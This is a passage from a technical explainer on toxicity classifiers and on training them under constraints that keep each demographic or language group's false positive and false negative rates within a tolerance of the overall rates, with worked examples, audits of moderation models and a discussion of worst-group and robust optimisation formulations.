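# Training toxicity classifiers under constraints that equalise error rates across demographic groups

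## Toxicity classifiers and their unequal mistakes

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how abusive a comment is. News sites, forums and social networks use them because they receive more comments than their moderators can read. The usual working definition of "toxic" comes from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it will probably drive people out of the conversation. Hate speech is narrower, since it attacks people over a characteristic such as race or religion, and cyberbullying research has its own definitions. Classifiers for all three work in much the same way.

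A toxicity classifier can be right about nine comments in ten and still err far more often on comments that mention gay people or are written in African-American English. One possible remedy is to constrain training so that each group's error rates must stay within a stated distance of the overall rates. Gencoglu (2020), in *Cyberbullying Detection with Fairness Constraints*, trained classifiers this way on four collections of online posts. Whether such a constraint helps depends on which errors it counts, which groups they affect, and why the error rates were unequal.

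### From a score to a decision

A toxicity classifier usually takes a single short text as input, without the surrounding thread or any information about the author. It outputs a number between 0 and 1. Most classifiers are neural networks trained on comments that human raters have labelled toxic or non-toxic. For each batch of comments, the training procedure compares the network's scores with the raters' labels and adjusts the network's weights to bring the scores slightly closer to the labels.

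Someone has to choose the threshold score above which a comment is flagged. A higher threshold spares more harmless comments but lets more abuse through, and there is no natural place to set it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study Jigsaw's Perspective API, for years the standard tool for this task, and found that researchers often used thresholds such as 0.7 without reporting the choice. The score itself is little help in choosing one, because Jigsaw scaled it against a test set that was half toxic, a very different proportion from that in real comment sections.

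Sites also differ in what they do with flagged comments. Some delete them, others hold them for a moderator or attach a warning, and some send only the cases close to the threshold to a human, as Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lost in Moderation*. Jigsaw itself advises against fully automating the decision.

A wrong flag harms the speaker, whose harmless comment is deleted or held for review, while a missed toxic comment harms the person it attacks. If wrong flags keep hitting the same community, its members may censor themselves or leave. The harm also depends on how a site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues imagine a classifier that scores every comment containing the word "gay" too high. On a site that deletes high-scoring comments, gay topics become hard to discuss. On a site where moderators review every comment before it appears, starting with the highest scores,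 those comments are published sooner and other comments wait longer.

### Counting the mistakes

The table below sets out invented counts for 1,200 comments, of which 200 mention some group A.

| | Mentions group A | Other comments | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, flagged | 45 | 75 | 120 |
| Toxic, not flagged | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Non-toxic, flagged | 30 | 54 | 84 |
| Non-toxic, not flagged | 120 | 846 | 966 |
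| Base rate | 25% | 10% | 12.5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 20% | 6% | 8% |
| Recall | 90% | 75% | 80% |
| Precision | 60% | 58% | 59% |

The base rate is the share of comments labelled "toxic", which is 50 out of 200 for group A. The false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that the classifier fails to flag, here 5 out of 50, and recall is the share it flags, 45 out of 50. The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments that it flags, 30 out of 150. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, 45 out of 75.

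This classifier is more than three times as likely to flag a harmless comment if it mentions group A. Its overall accuracy of 90.5% (1,086 of 1,200 comments) doesn't show this disparity. Precision doesn't show it either, because toxic comments are more common in group A. The larger number of correct flags there means that wrong flags make up almost the same share of all flags in both columns.

Equalized odds, a condition that Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016, rules such a gap out. Write $Y=1$ for a toxic comment, $\hat{Y}=1$ for a flag and $A$ for the group. The condition is that

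$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a)$$

has the same value for every group $a$, both for $y=0$ and for $y=1$. With $y=0$ this makes the false positive rates equal. With $y=1$ it makes recall equal, and therefore the false negative rates. Nothing in the condition asks for equal shares of flagged comments. A perfect classifier would flag 25% of the comments about group A and 10% of the others, and it would satisfy equalized odds with both error rates at zero.

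### Whose error rate

"Group" has several meanings in this literature, and they change who benefits when the rates become equal.

The most common way to define groups is by the identity that a comment mentions. This requires only the text, which helps because platforms rarely know their users' race or religion. But someone who writes about Muslims may not be Muslim, so a high FPR for this group burdens anyone who discusses the subject. The relevant identity terms also depend on the country. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025) uses its own list of 85 terms for groups in Dutch society, because a translated American list would have missed "Moroccan", the term for a prominent minority in the Netherlands, and needlessly included "Sikh".

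Other studies define the group by the person under attack. Singh and Hofenbitzer (2019), in *Fairness across Network Positions in Cyberbullying Detection Algorithms*, split Twitter messages by how well connected the recipient was. The detector they audited missed 19% of the bullying aimed at well-connected users and 47% of the bullying aimed at the rest. But its false positive rate was higher for messages sent to well-connected users, at 38% compared with 14% for the rest. The data included only 93 bullying messages, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

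A third definition groups texts by the author's dialect. A high FPR then silences speakers of that dialect, whatever they are talking about. Groups can be defined by language in a similar way. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) compared a published TikTok classifier's decisions on Vietnamese clips, English clips and clips whose language the software could not identify. They found no statistically significant gap, though their smallest group contained only twelve harmless clips.

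### Where the gap comes from

Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues traced this to the training data, 127,820 comments from the discussion pages of Wikipedia. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set, drawn from the same source, were toxic. If the training comments had the same base rate, Bayes' rule gives

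$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{"gay"}) = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58.$$

So more than half of the comments with the word were toxic. For "atheist" the same sum gives about 9%, close to the average.

A network trained on such data learns to raise the score whenever "gay" appears, because doing so brings the scores closer to the labels on average. To learn the exceptions, it would need many harmless comments containing the word, but by the same calculation there were only about 270. Toxic comments also tended to be short, so a short, friendly sentence containing "gay" resembled them in both length and wording.

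The researchers tested this explanation by correcting the imbalance. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which are almost never toxic, chosen so that each identity term had the normal share of toxic examples at each comment length. A control model received the same number of randomly chosen passages. They trained each version ten times and evaluated it on 77,000 sentences built from templates in which only the identity term varied, such as "I am [term]" and "I hate all [term]".

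The false positive equality difference, which adds up how far each term's FPR lies from the overall FPR, was 29% smaller in the balanced model than in the original, but 5% larger in the control. The improvement therefore came from the harmless examples of the terms rather than from the extra text alone. The equivalent sum for false negatives was also 16% smaller in the balanced model. On ordinary comments, the chance that a random toxic comment outscores a random harmless one barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. However, most of the false positive gap remained, and the templates are far simpler than what people write to each other.

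Dialect can also lead to unequal mistakes, even in text without identity terms. Sap and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that models trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to two times more likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in African-American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found the same tendency in all five.

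A higher rate of flags doesn't necessarily mean a higher FPR, because the two sets of tweets may have different base rates of toxicity. Another experiment by Sap's team makes that explanation less likely. When raters were told that a tweet was in African-American English, they were significantly less likely to call it offensive, which suggests that some of the training labels were wrong. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that the pattern persists in toxic-bert, a widely used open model that scores African-American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average.

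### Moderation systems in late 2026

Perspective, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, is in its last month. Jigsaw will end the service on December 31, 2026, and is offering users no direct help with migrating, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Many users are moving to large language models. The operator writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model judges each comment against it. Some customers of Discourse, which makes forum software, already use a language-model triage feature to do what its Perspective plugin did.

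Other models are built specifically for moderation, including OpenAI's free moderation endpoint, Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, and smaller open classifiers such as Detoxify, which was trained on Jigsaw's data. Thresholds are still needed. ShieldGemma, for instance, returns a probability that a comment breaks the policy, and someone has to choose the probability above which a comment is flagged.

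*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann et al., 2024) is the broadest audit of commercial moderation services. It tested five services on comments from four datasets, each half hateful and half not. On news-site comments, Perspective flagged 3.3% of the harmless comments and missed 20.9% of the toxic ones, while Google's Natural Language API flagged 58.4% of the harmless comments and missed 1.8% of the toxic ones.

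The differences between groups were sometimes extreme. Of 400 machine-generated statements about Jewish people, 200 were hateful, but Google's service flagged 385, so its FPR for that group was at least 92.5%. When the researchers replaced the majority term with "gay" in otherwise identical sentences, the score rose by 0.24 on average. Jigsaw's researchers had described this problem and published a way to reduce it seven years earlier.

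Language models seem to have a different pattern of errors. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four of them in September 2026 on 421 sentence templates, each filled in for seven groups. Averaged over hateful and harmless sentences, all four were right more than 95% of the time. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' stated reasons suggest a possible explanation. In 22 of 30 templates where Hy4 missed the statement about women, it called the hostility personal or denied that it targeted a group, yet it recognised the same words about another group as an attack on a protected group.

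False positives looked less alarming. GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points when the statements had identical wording across groups. Eight of its 13 false positives for Black people involved reclaimed slurs, words that a community has taken back for its own use. The template set includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups, so comparing raw false positive rates partly means comparing different sentences.

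These errors can still do harm. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave eight moderation and general-purpose models 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. All eight models did worst on the language reclaimed in Black communities. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three words, though it was designed for conversations with chatbots rather than public posts.

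Rewriting the policy, the obvious fix, has not worked very well so far. Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women fell to 6.7 points in Hy4 and 2.6 in DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language is not a violation, its scores fell for reclaimed uses but also, by less, for derogatory ones. An operator who trains a classifier or fine-tunes an open one can instead change the weights by training under constraints on error rates.

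### The comment collections

Most experiments with such constraints use a few public datasets. Wikipedia Talk contains comments posted between 2001 and 2016 on the discussion pages of Wikipedia articles, with labels for toxicity, aggression and personal attacks. Jigsaw released Civil Comments, a set of about 2 million comments from a commenting platform that closed in 2017, with labels for toxicity and for the identities mentioned. The Gab Hate Corpus contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, with labels for hate speech and for whether that speech concerns religion, race or nationality.

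The base rates in these collections differ a great deal. In the part of Civil Comments that Gencoglu used, 15.0% of the comments about men and 13.7% of those about women were toxic, compared with 11.4% overall. On Gab, hate speech made up 8.0% of all posts but 51.2% of the religion group and 53.7% of the race group. Training on the Gab posts therefore pushes a classifier much more strongly towards treating any mention of religion or race as a sign of hate.

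## Equal error rates as constraints with a tolerance

Ordinary training does nothing to stop a network from treating every mention of religion or race as a sign of hate. It searches for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the training comments, usually the cross-entropy

$$f_L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[\,y_j \log s_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-s_j)\,\bigr],$$

where $s_j$ is the network's score for comment $j$ and $y_j$ is 1 if raters labelled the comment toxic and 0 if they did not. A comment adds little to the sum when its score is close to its label. Groups appear nowhere in the formula, so a network can do badly on 2% of the comments while the average barely changes.

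Gencoglu keeps this loss but restricts the classifiers that count as solutions. With groups $G_1, \dots, G_N$, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta f_L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\mathrm{FNR} - \mathrm{FNR}_{G_i}| < \tau_{\mathrm{FNR}}, \quad |\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_{G_i}| < \tau_{\mathrm{FPR}} \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N.$$

The rates without a subscript are those for all comments together, and each $\tau$ is a tolerance, the most that a group's rate may differ from the overall rate. Each of the $N$ groups has two constraints, so there are $2N$ in total, or ten for a dataset in five languages. Gencoglu rewrites them as four, because training converges less easily with many constraints. Training requires a record of which group each comment belongs to, but the finished classifier needs only the text.

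An alternative is to add the gaps to the loss as weighted penalties. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) draw on their experience at Google to argue for constraints instead. The effect of a penalty weight depends on all the other terms in the loss, so someone has to find good weights by trial and error. A requirement of 80% recall in India means the same thing however many other constraints there are.

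### What the tolerance guarantees

The equality differences that Dixon and colleagues introduced for identity terms, FNED for false negatives and FPED for false positives, are the sums

$$\mathrm{FNED} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} |\mathrm{FNR} - \mathrm{FNR}_{G_i}|, \qquad \mathrm{FPED} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} |\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_{G_i}|.$$

Researchers still use them. *C2PO* (2025) applies them to bias in large language models, and *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) applies them with subject domains in place of demographic groups. Both papers add the two sums to get a single figure for total bias, as Gencoglu does.

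If the constraints hold, every term in FNED is below $\tau_{\mathrm{FNR}}$, so FNED is below $N\tau_{\mathrm{FNR}}$. The tolerance also limits how far apart two groups $a$ and $b$ can be, because the distance between them is at most the sum of their distances from the overall rate:

$$|\mathrm{FNR}_a - \mathrm{FNR}_b| \le |\mathrm{FNR}_a - \mathrm{FNR}| + |\mathrm{FNR} - \mathrm{FNR}_b| < 2\tau_{\mathrm{FNR}}.$$

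With a tolerance of 0.10 and an overall FNR of 0.30, one group could therefore have an FNR of 0.21 and another 0.39.

Neither bound works in reverse. Suppose a site has 1,000 toxic comments in three languages, and its classifier misses 300 of them:

| | Toxic comments | Missed | FNR | Gap to overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 200 | 84 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| English | 600 | 150 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| French | 200 | 66 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
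| All | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 | |

If the tolerance is 0.10, the constraint for Danish fails by 0.02 and the other two hold. Someone who checked only FNED and the widest difference between two languages would miss this violation, because FNED is 0.20, below $3 \times 0.10$, and the widest difference is 0.17, below $2 \times 0.10$. FNED also tends to grow with the number of groups, so it is a poor way to compare a dataset that has two groups with one that has five.

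The classifier could meet the constraint by catching six more of the toxic Danish comments, which would lower the FNR for Danish to 0.39 and the overall rate to 0.294, a gap of 0.096. It could also do so by missing 21 more of the toxic English comments, which would raise the overall rate to 0.321 and narrow the gap for Danish to 0.099 without protecting Danish readers any better. Training discourages this because missed comments increase the loss. However, if the Danish comments are hard to classify, missing more English comments may increase the loss less than catching more Danish ones. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and attributes it to fairness measures that reward equality alone.

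FNED, FPED and the constraints all apply to a classifier at one threshold. If an operator later raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, every group's error rates change, usually by different amounts, and the constraints may no longer hold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) proposed measures that avoid this dependence by comparing how scores are distributed in each group. These measures are useful for an audit, but the constraints limit decisions rather than scores.

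### Large groups set the standard

When each comment belongs to exactly one group, the overall FNR is a weighted average,

$$\mathrm{FNR} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \mathrm{FNR}_{G_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the group's share of the toxic comments. The same formula holds for the FPR with shares of the harmless comments.

These weights can be very lopsided. One of Gencoglu's datasets contains tweets in five languages, 78.1% of them in English. English tweets are also hateful slightly more often than average, so they make up about 83% of the hateful tweets, compared with 1.5% for Portuguese. If the FNR for English rises by ten percentage points, the overall FNR rises by about 8.3 points, whereas the same rise for Portuguese adds only 0.15 points. English can therefore hardly violate its own constraint, and in practice the constraints pull the error rates of the other four languages towards the English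 rate. That's desirable if the classifier works best in English, but if it worked worst in English, the constraints would pull the other languages towards a worse error rate.

Group sizes also affect how much inequality a given tolerance allows. Suppose the larger of two groups has a share $w$ of the toxic comments. If the groups' rates differ by $g$, the smaller group's rate is $wg$ from the overall rate, so the constraint limits $g$ to $\tau/w$. The rates can differ by almost $2\tau$ when the groups are equal in size, but only by about $1.06\tau$ when the larger group has 94% of the toxic comments.

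The groups don't have to cover all the comments. In the Gab Hate Corpus, more than 90% of the non-hateful posts belong to none of the three groups (religion, race and nationality), so the overall FPR is mostly the rate for posts about other things, which are much easier to recognise as harmless. To meet a tight constraint, a classifier would have to flag harmless posts about religion almost as rarely as harmless posts about anything else, despite the religion group's high base rate.

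Comparing the groups with each other avoids giving the largest one this role. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule, which LinkedIn uses to check models that score and rank candidates. A model shows a disparity under this rule if the highest group's false positive rate exceeds the lowest group's by more than a threshold. (LinkedIn divides a group's false positives by everyone in the group, rather than by its actual negatives.) The drawback is that the highest and lowest rates may both come from small groups, whose rates are noisy. Cotter's team prefers constraints that involve larger datasets because small ones increase the risk of overfitting and of useless solutions.

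### Gaps, caps and ratios

A constraint on error rates can be an absolute cap or a ratio rule instead of a limit on the gap. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, trains a toxicity classifier on Wikipedia comments and caps the FPR at 2% for comments that mention sexuality. These comments make up 1.3% of the dataset, and 37% of them are toxic. A ratio rule might require that no group's FPR exceed 1.25 times the overall FPR.

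The table below applies each kind of rule to some invented false positive rates.

| Overall FPR | Group's FPR | Gap below 1 point | Cap of 2% | Ratio of at most 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2.4% | passes | fails | fails |
| 0.2% | 1.8% | fails | passes | fails |
| 20% | 24% | fails | fails | passes |
| 40% | 40% | passes | fails | passes |

The gap rule permits a small difference between groups even when it is large in proportion to their error rates. The cap permits any inequality as long as every group stays below the limit, even if one group's harmless comments are nine times as likely to be flagged. The ratio rule permits wide gaps when error rates are high. In the last row, the classifier flags two in five harmless comments, and only the cap excludes it.

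These differences matter in practice because false positive rates are often low. Wang and Song found that GLM-5.3-Flash's FPR for statements about Black people was well above its rate for every other group. The model would pass a gap rule with a tolerance of ten points but clearly fail a ratio rule of 1.25.

More seriously, Cotter's team points out that training can satisfy a ratio rule by increasing the classifier's errors. If the overall FPR is 4% and a group's FPR is 7%, the ratio is 1.75. If the classifier then wrongly flags another 8% of the harmless comments in every group, the rates rise to 12% and 15%, and the ratio falls to 1.25 even though the gap is still three points. In the team's experience, additive limits are more likely to produce reasonable solutions for many kinds of constraint.

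A cap removes the incentive to level down, since making mistakes on other groups doesn't help any group meet it. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* recommends this approach, which it calls "minimum rate constraints", with a floor under each group's recall or selection rate. Cotter's team likewise proposes a minimum accuracy for every group, partly because some groups are much harder to classify than others. But a cap loose enough for the hardest group may leave large inequalities between the others, and if the caps are too strict, there may be no classifier that can meet them for both kinds of error.

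Gencoglu's constraints use the absolute value of the gap, so a group also violates them if its error rate is too far below the overall rate. In the example above, a French FNR of 0.15 would be a violation, even though it would mean better protection for French speakers. A one-sided rule, which requires only $\mathrm{FNR}_{G_i} - \mathrm{FNR} < \tau_{\mathrm{FNR}}$, would permit it. LinkedIn uses a one-sided rule for the quality of search rankings, where it looks for groups that fall too far below the overall average. For toxicity, the one-sided form seems closer to the purpose of preventing harm, but it no longer guarantees that the error rates of any two groups are within $2\tau$ of each other.

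### A useless classifier that passes

A classifier that never flags anything has an FPR of 0 and an FNR of 1 in every group, and one that flags everything has an FPR of 1 and an FNR of 0. In both cases each group's rates equal the overall rates, so the classifier meets all $2N$ constraints for any tolerance above zero. The constraints can therefore always be satisfied together, provided the network can give every comment the same score.

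This also limits how much the constraints can raise the training loss. If a network has to give every comment the same score, the loss is lowest when that score is the base rate. In the Civil Comments data that Gencoglu used, the base rate is 11.4%, so the loss is about 0.355, and the network flags nothing at the usual threshold of 0.5. The best classifier that meets the constraints can't have a higher loss than this network. As the tolerance shrinks, fewer classifiers meet the constraints, and the lowest achievable loss either stays the same or rises towards this limit.

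Gencoglu warns that very small tolerances may prevent training from converging or drive it to this trivial solution, but doesn't report a run in which that happened. In *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, Barthakur and Chamon (2025) tested small tolerances on COMPAS, a dataset on American criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. They required the classifier to give positive predictions at the same rate in every group. A tolerance of 0.0001 led to almost the same result as demanding exact equality, while a tolerance of 0.01 left noticeably larger disparities. Training didn't collapse in either case. However, the task was much simpler than judging comments, and the constraint ignored whether the predictions were correct.

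In another experiment, Cotter's team prescribed the same positive rate for all groups. A rate of 0.5 gave the same accuracy as the ordinary equality constraint, but rates of 0.1 and 0.9 gave classifiers that predicted nearly the same thing for everyone. The team also points out that very small tolerances can make an optimisation problem ill-conditioned, or highly sensitive to small changes, even in the simpler convex case. They advise leaving some room between the upper and lower limits to keep training stable.

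A further constraint, such as a minimum overall recall combined with a maximum overall FPR, can exclude the constant classifiers. Gencoglu notes that the same training method can handle limits on overall rates. With the added constraint, however, a solution may no longer exist. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) addresses this problem when adjusting an existing classifier by multiplying all the tolerances by a common factor and looking for the smallest factor at which a solution exists. The search always has an upper bound, because the existing classifier satisfies the constraints once the tolerances are as large as its own disparities. For instance, if its FPRs differ by 0.12 and the tolerance is 0.03, a factor of 4 is enough for that constraint. The paper leaves the people responsible for the application to decide whether to relax the FPR tolerance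 more than the FNR tolerance.

### Choosing the tolerance

The law offers little guidance on how large the tolerance should be. The best-known numerical standard is the four-fifths rule in the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which generally treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. The rule was written for hiring and concerns selection rates rather than error rates. It is also losing official support. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, although other agencies could continue to apply them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

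Published practice is not much more specific. Osoba's team writes the threshold in LinkedIn's rule as a symbol, without giving it a value. In production, LinkedIn looks for confidence intervals that don't overlap, then judges severity by the size of the difference. Whether intervals overlap depends heavily on the amount of data, so a gap of a tenth of a percentage point could count as a disparity with millions of comments, while a gap of ten points might not with a few dozen.

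Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, separate whether a disparity exists from whether it is too large. They applied their test to the COMPAS risk scores, measuring how often defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend. This share was higher for African-American defendants than for white defendants, by at least 2.5 percentage points at 90% confidence. That is a violation if the tolerance is one point, but the data do not establish a violation if the tolerance is three points. The right tolerance can't be determined statistically, and the paper leaves it to the legal, ethical or practical context.

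Gencoglu chose tolerances between 0.005 and 0.15 for the four datasets without explaining the individual values. For both kinds of error, the tolerance is larger wherever the unconstrained classifier's equality difference was larger, which suggests he chose them based on what seemed achievable. This is a sensible way to test a training method, but on a real site it would allow the most inequality where the classifier was already most unequal.

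It is better to start by translating the tolerance into numbers of comments. If a site receives 10,000 harmless comments a day that mention Muslims, an FPR tolerance of 0.03 allows the classifier to flag up to 300 more of them than it would at the overall rate. Similarly, we can express an FNR tolerance as the number of extra attacks that a group may have to read. People without training in machine learning can debate these numbers, and those who write the site's rules should choose them together with the affected communities. Engineers can help by training the classifier at several tolerances and reporting how many errors of each kind result.

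The two tolerances can differ. A site that deletes flagged comments automatically has more reason to keep $\tau_{\mathrm{FPR}}$ small than one where a moderator checks every flag. Gencoglu also suggests that different tolerances for different groups might give fairer results, though the site would then have more tolerances to choose. The site should fix them all before anyone sees the final test results, since otherwise it is easy to pick tolerances that the classifier happens to meet.

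## The worst-group form and robust optimisation

If every group's error rate has to stay within a tolerance of the overall rate, only the highest and the lowest group rates need checking. Gencoglu uses this fact to replace the $2N$ constraints with four:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_i \mathrm{FNR}_{G_i} - \mathrm{FNR} &< \tau_{\mathrm{FNR}}, &\qquad \mathrm{FNR} - \min_i \mathrm{FNR}_{G_i} &< \tau_{\mathrm{FNR}},\\
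\max_i \mathrm{FPR}_{G_i} - \mathrm{FPR} &< \tau_{\mathrm{FPR}}, &\qquad \mathrm{FPR} - \min_i \mathrm{FPR}_{G_i} &< \tau_{\mathrm{FPR}}.
\end{aligned}$$

Both versions allow the same classifiers. The condition $|\mathrm{FNR} - \mathrm{FNR}_{G_i}| < \tau_{\mathrm{FNR}}$ means that $\mathrm{FNR}_{G_i} - \mathrm{FNR} < \tau_{\mathrm{FNR}}$ and $\mathrm{FNR} - \mathrm{FNR}_{G_i} < \tau_{\mathrm{FNR}}$. The first inequality holds for all groups exactly when it holds for the group with the highest FNR, and the second exactly when it holds for the group with the lowest. The same argument applies to the FPR.

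Rewriting the constraints in worst-group form reduces their number from ten to four when the groups are five languages. With two groups there are four constraints in either form, so the rewriting does not reduce the number in two of Gencoglu's four experiments, one on comments about men and women and the other on older and newer comments.

### Training on the extreme groups

Although the two versions have the same solutions, training may take a different path to them. A violated constraint adds a penalty that pushes the network's weights towards satisfying it. In the original version, every group outside the tolerance contributes its own penalty, whereas in the worst-group version only the groups with the highest and lowest rates at that step contribute.

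Suppose the overall FNR is 0.30, the tolerance is 0.10, and the classifier misses 55% of the hateful tweets in Portuguese and 54% of those in Polish. Both languages violate the original constraints, but the worst-group version penalises only the Portuguese rate. Once that rate drops below the Polish one, the penalty switches to Polish, and if the next updates push the Portuguese rate back above the Polish one, it switches back.

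Gencoglu's argument that the rewriting makes convergence easier is plausible, because training has to find a suitable penalty weight for each constraint. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) shows that a solution may have to be a random mixture of several networks, but never more than one plus the number of constraints. Reducing ten constraints to four therefore also has a practical benefit, since it lowers the limit from eleven networks to five. Gencoglu reports no comparison of the two versions, so the effect on convergence remains untested on his data.

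Research on related methods gives some reason for caution. An earlier algorithm for protecting the worst group picked the group with the highest average loss at each step. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) instead adjusts group weights gradually, which it describes as important for stability. *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (2024) warns that a few outliers or wrong labels can keep one group's loss high and prevent the model from fitting the others.

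Small groups make the switching worse. Gencoglu trains on batches of 128 tweets, and given the dataset's proportions, a batch contains on average about 0.5 hateful tweets in Portuguese. If there is exactly one, the Portuguese FNR in that batch is either 0 or 1. Portuguese will then usually be one of the extreme groups, whatever its true error rate, and the penalty won't apply to languages with real but smaller violations.

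A smooth version of the maximum can reduce the switching. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses one for training language models on groups of prompts. Applied to group rates $r_1, \dots, r_N$, it would be

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\eta r_i},$$

which exceeds the true maximum by at most $(\log N)/\eta$. Its gradient mixes the groups' gradients in proportion to $e^{\eta r_i}$. With $\eta = 50$, Portuguese would get about 62% of the weight and Polish 38%, provided the other languages' rates are much lower. The price is a constraint that can be up to 0.032 stricter than intended with five languages, nearly a third of a tolerance of 0.10. A larger $\eta$ reduces this error but concentrates the weight on a single group again.

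### Two meanings of "robust"

Gencoglu calls the four-constraint version a robust optimisation problem because it is written in terms of the worst case, which here means the groups whose rates are furthest from the overall rate. The term usually means something else. In the standard sense, as *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) explains, some of the data in the problem are uncertain, and a solution has to satisfy the constraints for every value that the data might take. *Solution of Robust Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) writes the linear case as

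$$\min_x\; c^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \ge b \quad \text{for all } (A,b) \in \mathcal{U}.$$

Here $x$ is the decision, $c$ its costs, and $\mathcal{U}$ the set of possible values for the numbers in the constraints. Suppose a site has to hire moderators before it knows how many flags they will review. If each moderator can handle 100 flags a day and the site expects between 800 and 1,200, the robust solution is to hire twelve.

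The four constraints involve no such uncertainty. The groups form a known list, and training measures their error rates on labelled comments. The constraints do not protect against new slang, wrong group labels or an unrepresentative sample.

A worst-group objective does cover one kind of uncertainty, a possible change in the mix of groups after training. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) shows that minimising the worst group's loss also minimises the loss under the worst possible mix. This is because the overall loss is a weighted average of the group losses, which is highest when all the weight falls on the worst group. So if a classifier's FPR is at most 5% in every language, its overall FPR stays at or below 5% however the languages' shares change, as long as the comments within each language remain similar.

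Constraints on the gap to the overall rate don't have this property, because the overall rate depends on the mix of groups. In the earlier example of a site with three languages, the classifier met the tolerance of 0.10 once its FNR for Danish fell to 0.39. If English grows from 60% to 80% of the toxic comments, and Danish and French shrink to 10% each, the overall FNR falls from 0.294 to 0.272. The gap for Danish then exceeds the tolerance by 0.018, even though the classifier misses the same share of toxic comments in each language as before.

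### Minimising the largest of several losses

In machine learning, "robust optimisation" often refers to a more general problem, which Cotter and colleagues write as

$$\min_\theta \max_{i} g_i(\theta).$$

Each $g_i$ is a loss, such as the error rate of one group, and the aim is to make the largest of them as small as possible. They rewrite it as a constrained problem by adding a slack variable $\xi$, an extra number that training chooses along with the weights:

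$$\min_{\theta,\,\xi}\; \xi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \xi \ge g_i(\theta) \quad \text{for all } i.$$

For any fixed weights $\theta$, the smallest value of $\xi$ that meets the constraints is the largest of the losses. Minimising over $\xi$ and $\theta$ together therefore gives the same answer as the original problem, and any training method that handles constraints can be used.

Another approach fixes $\xi$ and tests whether some classifier can keep every loss below it. If the smallest achievable $\xi$ lies between 0 and 0.40, the first test uses 0.20, and the next uses 0.10 if the first succeeds or 0.30 if it fails. Six tests narrow the range to less than 0.01, but each may require training a network.

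Gencoglu's problem instead puts the maximum in the constraints and keeps the average loss as the objective. Moving the gaps into the objective would be a mistake, because a classifier that flags nothing would then be a perfect solution with $\xi = 0$.

### The worst-case objective for toxicity

The TensorFlow tutorial with the 2% cap, *Wiki Talk Comments Toxicity Prediction*, then switches to a version of the general problem and minimises

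$$\tfrac12 \max\{\mathrm{FPR}, \mathrm{FPR}_{G_1}, \dots, \mathrm{FPR}_{G_N}\} + \tfrac12 \max\{\mathrm{FNR}, \mathrm{FNR}_{G_1}, \dots, \mathrm{FNR}_{G_N}\}.$$

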